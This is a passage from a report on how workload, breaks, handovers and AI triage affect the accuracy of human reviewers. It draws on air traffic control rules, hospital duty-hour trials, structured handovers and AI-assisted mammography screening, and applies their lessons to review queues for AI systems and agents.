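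Monitoring is also of little use when there are no spare staff to change the roster. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, says that staff shortages often push controllers beyond their limits. It wants working time limited to an average of 32 hours a week, including breaks. A tired employee can cite a fixed limit, whereas a risk assessment leaves the employer to judge whether one more shift is acceptable. A fixed maximum with monitoring below it therefore seems safer than monitoring alone.

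### The first minutes after taking over

When a controller takes a break, another controller has to take over live traffic. Incident analyses have found clusters of errors in the first 15 to 30 minutes after a controller takes over a position, before they have a full picture of the aircraft and of what the previous controller has promised each pilot.

Part of this pattern arises because every stretch of work has a first half-hour, but many stretches end before the fourth. If half of all stretches last one hour and half last two, the first half-hour accounts for a third of all time worked, so a third of errors would occur then even if the risk never changed. Researchers need to compare errors per hour at each stage and allow for the possibility that managers open or hand over positions when traffic is changing.

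A relief briefing is meant to prevent such errors. Under the FAA's procedure, the incoming controller first watches the position and studies the displays. The outgoing controller then goes through a checklist aloud, including weather, equipment and unfinished agreements with other controllers. The two explicitly agree on when responsibility passes. Finally, the outgoing controller checks that nothing is missing and watches for a while in case the incoming controller needs help. Hospitals face the same problem when one doctor takes over another's patients.

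Handovers limit how short a controller's turn at a position should be. If it takes ten minutes to build a full picture of the traffic, a controller who changes position every 20 minutes spends half the time without one.

### Which limits suit a review queue

| | Cervical slides in the US | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule limits | Slides per day, and so slides per hour | Time at the position, length of duty, rest between duties |
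| Who chooses the number | The government sets a maximum and supervisors may lower it | Providers in the UK and EU; the FAA and the union in the US |
| Differences between people | A personal limit, reviewed every six months | Mostly the same limits for everyone on a roster |
| How errors come to light | Rechecks of slides called negative | Reports of incidents and of fatigue |
| What happens to extra work | It can wait | Another controller takes it, or traffic slows down |

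Most review queues are more like cervical slide screening than air traffic control. Each case is separate, so a reviewer can finish one, take a break and start the next without a briefing. Breaks can therefore be as frequent as the evidence justifies. The exceptions are cases that are still developing, such as an AI agent in the middle of a long task or a group of accounts taking part in one attack. A reviewer who leaves partway through such a case should brief the next one, and it may be better to let the first reviewer finish before taking a break.

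When cases differ a lot in length, the limit should be on time, or the cases should be weighted. Weighting needs a safeguard like the task force's minimum of 15% full examinations, because otherwise people can do more cases by looking less closely. The hourly limit on slides is worth copying because it stops people from rushing to reach a daily cap. Counting work for every employer toward the same limit is also worth copying, because otherwise a moderator or labeller who works through three online platforms could reach a safe limit on each and do three times as much as is safe.

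Rules on rest between shifts apply unchanged to review queues, because sleepiness does not depend on what people are deciding. Many queues run through the night, and reviewers scheduled for a late shift followed by an early one are sleepy for the second.

Air traffic control also offers an example of how to handle a staff shortage. During the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, controllers worked without pay and absences rose. The FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports instead of expecting the remaining controllers to handle normal traffic. A company that follows Reid and colleagues' advice to slow the system down when reviewers are overloaded will probably lose money, as the airlines did.

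### AI oversight rules

The EU's AI Act contains no comparable limits. Article 14, which does not yet apply, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The measures must match the risk. The article does not mention caseloads, breaks or a minimum time per decision. The only number it sets is for systems that identify someone remotely from a face or other bodily feature. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

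Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight. The law firm DLA Piper notes that companies may promise a person "in the loop" in their documents but give that person little time in the actual workflow.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more detail. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends healthy working hours and enough time for each review. The time needed depends on the decision. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving, for example, takes less time than judging whether the driver has committed an offence. The EDPS also warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare, and suggests second readers and planted test cases like those at airports.

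Two of its examples show what happens without such conditions. In Poland, employment advisers could overrule software that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged them from overruling it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check the automated debt notices, but managers set volume targets and many employees sent the notices out without a proper review. A workload limit would have helped the Polish advisers more than the Australian staff, who also needed managers to drop the targets.

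The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, rotation between tasks, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. Staff should not do other work while overseeing a system. Institutions should also plant anomalies and record how quickly and accurately people respond. The checklist is voluntary and lets each institution set the maximum workload and the length of the cool-down. It does suggest auditing 10% of past decisions, the same share of negative slides that American laboratories must recheck.

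An institution that has to set its own maximum workload could follow Moriarty's suggestion and start from the hit rate it needs. It could have reviewers work at two or three different speeds, in random order, on cases with known answers, and choose the fastest speed that achieves that hit rate. Testing the whole team together would avoid a problem found in cytology, where six months of rechecks reveal only a handful of one person's mistakes, too few to set a personal limit. It would need to repeat the test whenever the AI system changes, because a new version may send reviewers harder cases at the same rate.

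## Hospital shifts: shorter hours against more handovers

American hospitals have run four well-known trials that randomly assigned doctors in training to different working hours, which few employers do. These doctors, called residents (or interns in their first year), traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more, so the trials concern lost sleep more than long runs of decisions. They matter to a queue designer because they show what else changes when an employer shortens people's hours. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) point out in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* that shorter hours must increase either the number of patients each doctor covers or the number of handovers, in which one person passes ongoing work and its context to the next.

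### A fourth intern in Boston

The 2004 trial took place in two intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared a unit's work. They stayed overnight every third night, were scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week and could be on duty for 34 continuous hours. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, shifts lasted at most about 16 hours and the scheduled week fell to 60 to 63 hours. Each intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, and the pairing of schedule and unit was random.

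Doctors hired as observers followed the interns day and night. Two more doctors, who did not know which schedule an intern was on, then judged each suspected error. A serious error was one that harmed a patient or could well have done so. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one. Serious diagnostic errors fell most, from 18.6 to 3.3. The interns also slept nearly an hour more per day on the new schedule.

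Most of these errors did no detectable harm. The rate of preventable injuries in the two units was almost identical on the two schedules, at 38.6 and 38.5 per 1,000 patient-days, but the trial was far too small to show whether the schedule affected injuries. It had an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in the injuries that interns caused. The observers also knew which schedule was in use, which could have affected what they reported.

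The fourth intern kept the load constant, because four people working 60 hours a week supply the same 240 hours as three working 80. But the number of handovers increased, and they often went badly. The schedule gave the day and evening intern an hour of overlap with the night intern, but the interns never fully adopted a template the researchers designed for the notes. Some night interns did not know the history of patients admitted during the day and described them poorly on the next morning's rounds. Errors still fell, so in these two units the benefit of more sleep outweighed the harm from poor handovers.

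### Two national trials of the rules

In 2003 the body that accredits American training programmes limited residents to 80 hours a week on average and 24 hours per shift. It allowed four more hours for handing over patients, according to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*. In 2011 it cut the shift limit for interns to 16 hours, but the change came with no firm limit on workload and no money for extra staff. Two national trials then compared programmes that followed these rules with programmes that could schedule longer shifts within the 80-hour week.

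The first trial, FIRST, published in 2016, randomised 117 surgical programmes. Death or a serious complication followed 9.1% of operations in flexible programmes and 9.0% in standard ones. But most first-year surgical residents spend less than half their time in the operating room, so surgical complications may be a poor measure of how well they work. From 2017, the accrediting body again allowed first-year residents to work 24 to 28 hours at a stretch.

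The second trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal-medicine programmes in the 2015–2016 academic year. A summary from a US government health agency, AHRQ PSNet's *Patient safety outcomes under flexible and standard resident duty-hour rules* (2019), reports no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. Mortality fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in standard ones, so the standard programmes improved by about 0.4 percentage points more. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the flexible rules "noninferior" if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point. The upper limit of their estimate was 0.93 points, so the flexible rules passed, but the result is consistent with anything from no extra deaths to about nine per 1,000 patients. Flexible programmes did not pass the same test for readmissions within 30 days or for unusually long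 stays.

The trial could not show much about tiredness because the two groups slept for nearly the same time. Physician's Weekly (2019) gives the averages as 6.85 hours a day under flexible rules and 7.03 under standard ones, a difference of 11 minutes. Penn LDI's *Do Longer Shifts Affect Residents' Sleep or Patient Safety* explains that interns in flexible programmes slept over an hour less when on call but caught up on days off. Their alertness may have been worse, although they did not report more sleepiness. Earlier results from the trial, summarised on the Johns Hopkins blog Medicine Matters, showed that interns in both groups spent similar shares of their time on patients and education. Interns were less satisfied with their education under the flexible rules, but their programme directors were more satisfied.

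Deaths are also an indirect measure of a doctor's judgment, because colleagues catch many errors and patients survive most of the rest. A review team that evaluated a new break schedule by counting lawsuits would have the same problem.

Other evidence is mixed. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a set of French recommendations for intensive care, describes a trial of 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules that found no difference in adverse events. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review, reports conflicting results on tiredness. In one trial, emergency doctors showed changes in mental performance after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift. In another, children's doctors were about as tired on shorter shifts as on longer ones.

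### Why errors rose in ROSTERS

The fourth trial, ROSTERS, was supposed to confirm the Boston result on a larger scale. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) compared a schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more with one that limited shifts to 16 hours, in six children's intensive-care units. Each unit used both schedules for eight months, in random order, after a four-month settling-in period. Observers again followed the residents, for 72,102 hours.

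| | Long shifts | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours slept per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Days with under four hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

The residents slept more and did better on tests of alertness, yet made more serious errors. The raw rate rose by 23%. After adjusting for differences between units and periods, Landrigan and colleagues estimated the increase at 53%, with a margin of error from 37% to 72%.

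The most likely explanation is load compression, where the same work has to fit into fewer working hours. If three residents each work 80 hours a week on a ten-patient unit, they supply 240 hours of cover. A week has 168 hours, so an average of 1.43 residents are on duty, with seven patients each. If the hospital cuts each resident's week to 60 hours without hiring anyone, cover falls to 180 hours, and an average of 1.07 residents are on duty, with 9.3 patients each. The residents are better rested, but each has a third more patients while on duty. Adding a fourth resident would bring the figure back to seven, and the Boston trial avoided the problem in this way.

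In ROSTERS, the shorter week explains only part of the rise in average load from 6.7 patients to 8.8. Cutting the week from 68.4 hours to 61.9 would have raised the average to about 7.4. The units also had 7% more patient-days on the shorter schedule, which would bring it to about 7.9. The rest presumably came from how each unit rebuilt its roster, since the trial left staffing to the units.

Handovers are the other possible cause of the increase in errors, because more patients changed hands each evening in all six units. Landrigan and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since errors rose in only three units and fell steeply in one. Errors had also fallen in Boston despite extra handovers. Handovers alone are therefore unlikely to have caused the increase, but they could still have done more damage in the busiest units, where residents had the least time to explain their patients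 to each other.

The same compression can happen in a review queue. In the earlier example, 7.5 reviewers work an eight-hour shift without breaks and spend three minutes on each of 1,200 cases. If their manager adds a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of reviewing but hires nobody, their total reviewing time falls from 60 hours to 40, and each case gets two minutes. The breaks would then have to improve judgment enough to make up for losing a third of the reading time. The experiments with cervical slides give reason to doubt that they would, because screeners who cut their time per slide by about a quarter flagged fewer abnormal slides.

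### How far to trust the adjustment

Landrigan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of workload by adding the number of patients per resident to their statistical model. When they treated workload as a continuous variable, the shorter schedule appeared to reduce errors by 46%. When they sorted workload into four groups, the apparent reduction was 26%, and with three groups the shorter schedule appeared to increase errors by 32%. The estimate is unreliable because its direction changes with the number of groups, and the researchers describe the model as unstable and the finding as exploratory.

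The instability is unsurprising because the trial calculated load only once for each unit on each schedule, which gives 12 values for six units and two schedules. From those 12 combinations, the continuous model has to estimate ten quantities: a separate error level for each of the six units, an effect of the schedule, an effect of the period and two terms for load. That leaves almost nothing to check the model against. Thousands of patient-days make the estimate of each unit's error rate more precise, but they add no new combinations of load and schedule.

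The study also randomized only the order of the schedules, not the number of patients per resident, so busy units may differ from quiet ones in supervision, equipment or the severity of their patients' illnesses.

Errors rose on the shorter schedule in the three units that started with the most patients per resident, and fell in the unit that started with the fewest. If patient load were unrelated to the change in errors, a match this close would occur by chance about once in 60 times. But the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and with only six units they might have found another characteristic that matched just as well. The risk of error on the shorter schedule also ranged from about a quarter of the risk on the longer one to almost six times as high, and a difference that large is hard to attribute to two extra patients.

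Everyone else's errors rose too, from about 52 to 84 per 1,000 patient-days (each unit's total minus the residents' errors), which complicates the explanation. In Boston, other people's errors had hardly changed. Overstretched residents may have passed work to colleagues or left them without help. Alternatively, the staff who collected the data knew the schedule and may have found more errors of every kind during the shorter one. The doctors who classified the errors did not know the schedule, but they saw only the errors those staff had collected.

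The title of Brigham and Women's Hospital's news item about the trial, *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, overstates the evidence. According to the item, one unit had four or five patients per resident before the change and another had ten. Charles Czeisler, one of the researchers, suggests that a 25% increase pushed units like the second to a "breaking point". If he is right, shorter hours could be safe for a team with spare capacity but not for one that is already struggling.

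ROSTERS establishes that better-rested people can make more errors after a change of schedule. It gives good reason to suspect that workload is the cause, but it doesn't show how many cases per hour would bring a reviewer to Czeisler's breaking point. A manager who introduces breaks or shorter shifts should therefore hold the time per case constant, or at least record it. Otherwise a trial of breaks may fail because reviewers had to hurry.

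### A structured handover

Hospitals can also try to make each handover less harmful. The best-known method is I-PASS, named for the five elements of a handover listed in Landrigan (2024), *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care*. The outgoing doctor states how sick the patient is (illness severity), summarises the case (patient summary), lists what remains to be done (action list), and explains what might go wrong and how to respond (situational awareness with contingency planning). The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back (synthesis by the receiver). Air traffic controllers' relief briefings serve a similar purpose.

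Nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada introduced the I-PASS handover program between 2011 and 2013, with results published in 2014. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took 2.4 minutes per patient before the program and 2.5 minutes after.

All nine hospitals adopted the programme, so there was no comparison group. The Hospitalist (2015) notes that a before-and-after comparison cannot establish what caused the improvement. Two details make the programme a plausible cause. Injuries that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests that the patients had not simply become easier to treat. A better account of the patient should also help most with diagnosis and history-taking, and errors in those fell while errors with medication and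 procedures did not. However, only six of the nine hospitals had a clear reduction in errors.

Besides introducing a list of headings, the hospitals had residents attend a two-hour workshop and practise handovers, and senior doctors watched real handovers and gave feedback. The Boston interns had a template but no formal training in teamwork, and they never fully adopted the template. A review team that adds five handover boxes to its software will probably get a result closer to Boston's unless somebody checks what people write in them.

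A later programme took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, including some that treat adults. Landrigan reports that the share of handovers with all five elements rose from 21% to 64% for spoken handovers and from 10% to 67% for written ones. Both were below the programme's 75% target. Harm from poor handovers fell by 42%, or by 47% according to *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication*, an article about the published study.

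That figure is much weaker evidence than the one from 2014. In the later programme, the residents themselves estimated how many patients a bad handover had harmed during their latest period on the ward. People who have just taken a course on better handovers may well report fewer bad ones. The hospitals also came from a pool of more than 80 that had volunteered, and Landrigan co-founded the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute. The programme shows that busy hospitals can change how people hand over patients, but it adds little to the evidence that this prevents harm.

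### Cases that need their history

An intensive-care patient comes with days of test results, failed treatments and tentative suspicions. Many cases in a review queue have no such history. For example, a reviewer usually needs only the question and the answer to judge whether a chatbot explained how to make a poison. If that reviewer goes on a break, the next one sees the same text, so the handover loses only the time the first reviewer has already spent on the case.

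Other cases depend on their history. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about fermentation equipment, then filters, then a particular microbe, in separate conversations over three weeks. Each question looks harmless, but a reviewer who has followed the account may recognise a pattern that a colleague who opens only the latest conversation would miss. History also matters when reviewing an AI agent halfway through a long task, because the meaning of its next action depends on what it has already changed.

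The difference comes partly from the software. If the screen shows the account's earlier flags and what reviewers decided about them, the case becomes more self-contained. But the software cannot show what a previous reviewer thought or learned outside it, such as information from a phone call or an explanation they considered and ruled out.

To measure how much its cases depend on history, a team can have two groups of reviewers judge a sample of decided cases, one from the screen alone and the other with the first reviewer's notes as well. If the two groups decide about equally well, the team can rotate reviewers and schedule breaks without worrying about handovers. For categories in which the notes make a large difference, the software could send every case from one account to the same person and let reviewers finish an investigation before their break starts.

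Some investigations will still be open at the end of a shift. If each handover takes 2.5 minutes, as in the I-PASS hospitals, handing over 12 cases takes two reviewers half an hour each. That is much less time than restarting 12 investigations would take, but the roster has to include the overlap, because otherwise people will rush handovers as they leave.

### The note that travels with a case

Reviewers on different shifts or continents often cannot talk to each other, so a written note has to do most of the work. Here is an example, based on the I-PASS elements, for a payment that an AI agent was about to send when a reviewer stopped it:

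| Part of the note | Example |
|---|---|
| Urgency | Payment of $18,400 on hold. The supplier expects it by 5 p.m. today. |
| Summary | The agent is paying this month's invoices. This one gives a different bank account from the supplier's last 11 invoices. |
| Checked so far | The amount and goods match the purchase order. I called the supplier's number in our records at 2.10 p.m. and nobody answered. |
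| Still to do | Call again. Do not use the phone number on the invoice. |
| If things change | If the agent tries to pay the same account again, pause the whole task. If nobody answers by 4.30 p.m., tell the customer that the payment will be late. |
| Next reviewer's reply | "New bank details unconfirmed. I will call the number in our records and keep the payment on hold until someone confirms them." |

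The line about the unanswered call keeps the next reviewer from assuming that nobody has called, or that somebody has already confirmed the account. The reply at the end takes a few seconds and shows whether the note made sense. If reviewers don't talk to each other live, the software could require this reply before the next reviewer can release the payment.

The example does not include the first reviewer's opinion about whether the invoice is fraudulent. Whether a handover should include that opinion depends on why the case is changing hands. If the first reviewer's shift has ended, the second reviewer is continuing the same investigation and needs to know where it was heading. I-PASS starts with a judgment of how severe the illness is, because the incoming doctor has to decide whom to see first. Withholding a strong suspicion of fraud could leave the team too late to stop a second payment.

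When a reviewer escalates a case because they are unsure, the second reviewer is supposed to judge it independently, and seeing the first opinion can undermine that. Suppose each reviewer gets 20% of such cases wrong and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong in 4% of cases. If the second reviewer simply adopts the first opinion half the time, both will be wrong in 12%, and their agreement will make those mistakes look like sound decisions. Some breast-screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second for this reason.

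None of the hospital studies compared handovers with and without the first doctor's opinion, so the choice rests on reasoning. A sensible compromise for uncertain cases is to let the second reviewer read the facts and record a provisional decision before seeing the first opinion. The second reviewer can still change the decision afterwards, and the log will record how often that happens. For urgent cases, the software should show everything at once.

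A note can still be slanted when the verdict is hidden, because the first reviewer chooses which facts to include. A note that mentions the new bank account but not the matching purchase order would suggest fraud. Asking reviewers to record the strongest fact on each side would help, as would linking to the original material if the second reviewer has time to open it.

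## Separating easy cases from hard ones

Triage reduces the amount of work reviewers have to do, while breaks, caps and shorter shifts spread the same cases over more hours or more people. Typically, a model estimates the probability that each case is bad, and the designer sets two thresholds. The software approves everything below the lower threshold and blocks everything above the upper one, or sends those cases for a quick check. Cases in between get a full review.

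Costs can determine the thresholds. Suppose a three-minute review costs $2, a missed bad payment costs $1,000 and a wrongful block costs $20. If a case has probability p of being bad, approving it automatically costs an average of 1,000p dollars, and blocking it automatically costs an average of 20(1 − p) dollars. If reviewers never made mistakes, reviewing a case would always cost $2 and would be the cheapest option for p between 0.2% and 90%.

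Reviewers' mistakes shrink that range a great deal. If they miss 15% of bad cases and block 10% of harmless ones, the average cost of reviewing a case is

2 + 20 × 0.1 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × 0.15 × p

Review is now the cheapest option only for payments with a risk between about 0.5% and 10%. Above 10%, blocking a payment without review costs less than reviewing it and risking a miss, because one miss does as much damage as 50 wrongful blocks.

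This calculation assumes that reviewers do equally well at every score and that the scores are accurate, so that one in a hundred cases scored 1% is bad. Scores that were accurate in testing may not be accurate on new cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms and then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, where its results did not affect care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the thresholds needed resetting.

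### Errors that never reach the queue

When a model gives a dangerous case a score near zero, no reviewer sees the case, and the queue's records don't show the mistake. People may complain when the software blocks their harmless requests, but someone who received instructions for a weapon will not. Retraining the model only on cases that people reviewed won't correct the error either.

The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the cases the software settled. The sample has to cover the whole range of scores, because checking only cases near a threshold would leave out the ones the model was most confident about.

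A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, shows how testing a model only on the cases reviewers caught can mislead. It compared two versions of a model that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which come to light after a negative result and before the next screening. Some of those cancers were probably not yet visible at the time. Even so, a team that tested the new version only on cancers found at screening would have seen a clear improvement without learning that the model was no better at spotting the ones reviewers had missed.

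Suppose the software approves 600 cases a day and reviewers recheck 5% of them, or 30. If they find nothing bad in 20 days, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of the approved cases are bad. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases rechecked. There could still be up to about three bad cases a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean rechecks, or 100 days.

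These figures also assume that reviewers catch every bad case when they recheck the sample. Reviewers will expect to find no bad cases in a folder labelled "approved by the model", so it is safer to mix the sample into the ordinary queue without a label. The team then has to act on the results, rather than stop sampling as U.S. Bank did.

### One reader or two in Sweden

The best evidence for triage comes from MASAI, a trial of AI-supported breast screening at four sites in southwest Sweden (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists were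 told to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to look at the images themselves before displaying the marks.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the interval cancers that appeared over the following two years.

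| | AI-supported | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial met its main aim of showing that interval cancers would not be more than 20% more common with AI support. Their rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

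The rise in the hit rate is hard to interpret because extra detections increase it even when interval cancers do not fall. The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI-supported group had also had 93 interval cancers, its hit rate would still have been 78.4%. Some of the 76 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the slowest-growing kind of very early cancer, which is reassuring, but the least aggressive grade of invasive cancer rose from 67 cases to 100.

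MASAI also changed two things at once. It removed the second reader for about 93% of women and gave the first reader a score and marks on the image. The extra cancers were presumably found because of that help, since removing a reader is unlikely to increase detection. The trial therefore supports combining lighter review with assistance for the remaining reader, but provides little evidence about triage alone. It did not test automatic approval, because a radiologist read every mammogram.

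The researchers showed radiologists the scores partly to exploit the prevalence effect. They hoped that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring mammograms, where cancer is rare, and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top group, so they did not simply follow the software.

### Readers who chose their cases in Germany

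PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, used software with two thresholds. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that the software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal and selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious examinations harmless, an alert marked the area of concern and prompted a second look. The alert came after the radiologist's first judgment, so it could not influence that judgment. It appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer.

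After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. But the researchers did not assign examinations at random. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to open it in the AI software. Some used that software to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. This left the comparison group with more of the suspicious cases, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

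Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Correcting for who read each examination and whether the software had tagged it normal widened the gap. That correction is sensible, but it may not account for every reason a radiologist switched. Some members of the research team also work for Vara, which makes the software. PRAIM shows that triage can work across many sites and types of equipment, while MASAI is better evidence that AI support caused the improvement.

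PRAIM also hints at how a "normal" tag affects the person reading the case. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where the reading software did not show the tag, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The counts are small, and radiologists may have switched to the other software for tagged examinations that looked odd. Still, one would expect this difference if people read less carefully once software has tagged a case normal. The typical reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert.

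Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The AI group would have lost those 20 cancers and avoided 1,905 recalls, which is about 94 false alarms for each cancer. Its adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the comparison group's. The calculation includes only cancers that somebody found, and the study had not yet followed the women long enough to count the interval cancers. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as well without the easy ones.

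### What remains in the queue

Removing half of the cases removes less than half of the work, because easy cases are quick. Suppose triage settles 600 of the 1,200 cases in the earlier example. If those cases took one minute each and the rest average five, the work falls from 60 hours to 50, a saving of 17%.

PRAIM's reading times show a milder version of the same pattern. Leaving the tagged examinations unread would cut the number of readings by 56.7% but reading time by only about 43%, because the tagged examinations took an average of 39 seconds to read, compared with 67 for the others.

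| | Before triage | After triage |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,200 | 600 |
| Average time per case | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total reviewing time | 60 hours | 50 hours |
| Reviewers needed at 100% utilisation | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Decisions per reviewer per day | 160 | 96 |
| Bad cases, if the software wrongly approves one | 12 (1%) | 11 (1.8%) |

If a manager expects to save half of the review time and cuts the team from 7.5 people to 3.75, reviewers will have three minutes for cases that need five. The same kind of load compression probably raised errors in the ROSTERS hospitals. Keeping all 7.5 people would free 80 minutes a day per person, enough for a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of review. Rechecking the daily sample of 30 easy cases would take about half an hour of the team's combined freed time.

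Higher prevalence should help reviewers notice bad cases, but removing half of a queue can at most double the prevalence. Fleck and Mitroff compared prevalences that differed fivefold, such as 2% and 10%. Triage would have to leave only about 110 cases to reach 10% in this example. The benefit is also uncertain, since people supervising an agent in Yan's experiment blocked no more of its unrequested actions when a model had removed the routine actions.

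Losing the easy cases may also make the work more tiring. A one-minute case between two difficult ones gives a reviewer a little relief, as gaps between bags may have done for Buser's airport screeners. After triage, the same reviewer faces 96 decisions in a row that the model could not settle.

### Little direct evidence on fatigue

No trial in this report measures whether reviewers tire faster or judge less well once AI has removed the easy cases. MASAI comes closest, but its radiologists still saw many easy mammograms. Mammograms that the AI scored as high-risk made up about 12% of their readings, and would have made up roughly 7% if two radiologists had read every mammogram.

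Evidence on burnout is slightly discouraging, though it comes from a survey that did not separate triage from other uses of AI. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China. After weighting to make the groups comparable, 40.9% of those who regularly used AI to interpret images met the criteria for burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. The odds were higher still among consistent users. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show whether AI use or burnout came first. Before weighting, AI users also read more images, a median of 131 a day compared with 100, and busy departments may be more likely to buy AI.

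Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, reviewed the literature and found limited, conflicting and inconclusive evidence that AI reduces burnout. A company should therefore not assume that triage will leave its reviewers less tired.

An organization could test a reduced queue by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the review team while the other half keeps the full queue. Both groups should work the same hours and receive the same seeded test cases. If the group with the reduced queue starts the day with a higher hit rate but loses the advantage by the afternoon, a pattern that daily averages alone would hide, it probably needs more breaks than the old schedule allowed.

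### Who chooses the next case

Letting reviewers pick their next case may slow them down. In *Discretionary Task Ordering* (2015, published in full in 2018), Ibanez, Clark and colleagues analysed 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Cases arrived in each doctor's queue at random. Doctors were expected to take the first one, but they could skip ahead, and they tended to pick cases that looked quick or resembled others they were reading. Pearson reports in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* that skipping ahead raised reading times by 13%. The radiology practice could have saved 2,494 hours a year if everyone had kept to the order.

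Picking the quickest case was especially inefficient. Estimates from models in the online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues show that reading took about 15% longer when doctors skipped ahead to the quickest case than when they took an unrelated case in order, and about 6% longer when they skipped ahead to a case of the same type. When the next case in order happened to be of the same type, reading was about 1% faster. Repetition therefore saves a little time, but people lose more by searching the list for similar cases. The delay shrank with experience, although experienced doctors also skipped ahead more often.

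These results concern speed and don't show whether doctors who chose their own cases read them more accurately. In the queue of 600 five-minute cases, taking 13% longer on half of them would add more than three hours of work a day, about a third of the time triage had saved.

Choice also lets people avoid hard cases. Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020), in *The psychology of task management*, call the preference for small tasks, even when it is inefficient, the "smaller tasks trap". Government Executive (2017) reports on a study in which emergency doctors who increasingly favoured easy patients became less productive over time. The researchers thought these doctors were missing chances to learn. The result needs some caution because one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected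 the data for Gino's joint papers, includes this study.

Pay can make the avoidance worse. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* reports that remote radiologists appear to choose lucrative scans over more urgent ones. Many earn a fixed amount per scan, however long it takes, according to Imaging Technology News. A content moderator paid a bonus per decision has the same reason to leave long cases to others.

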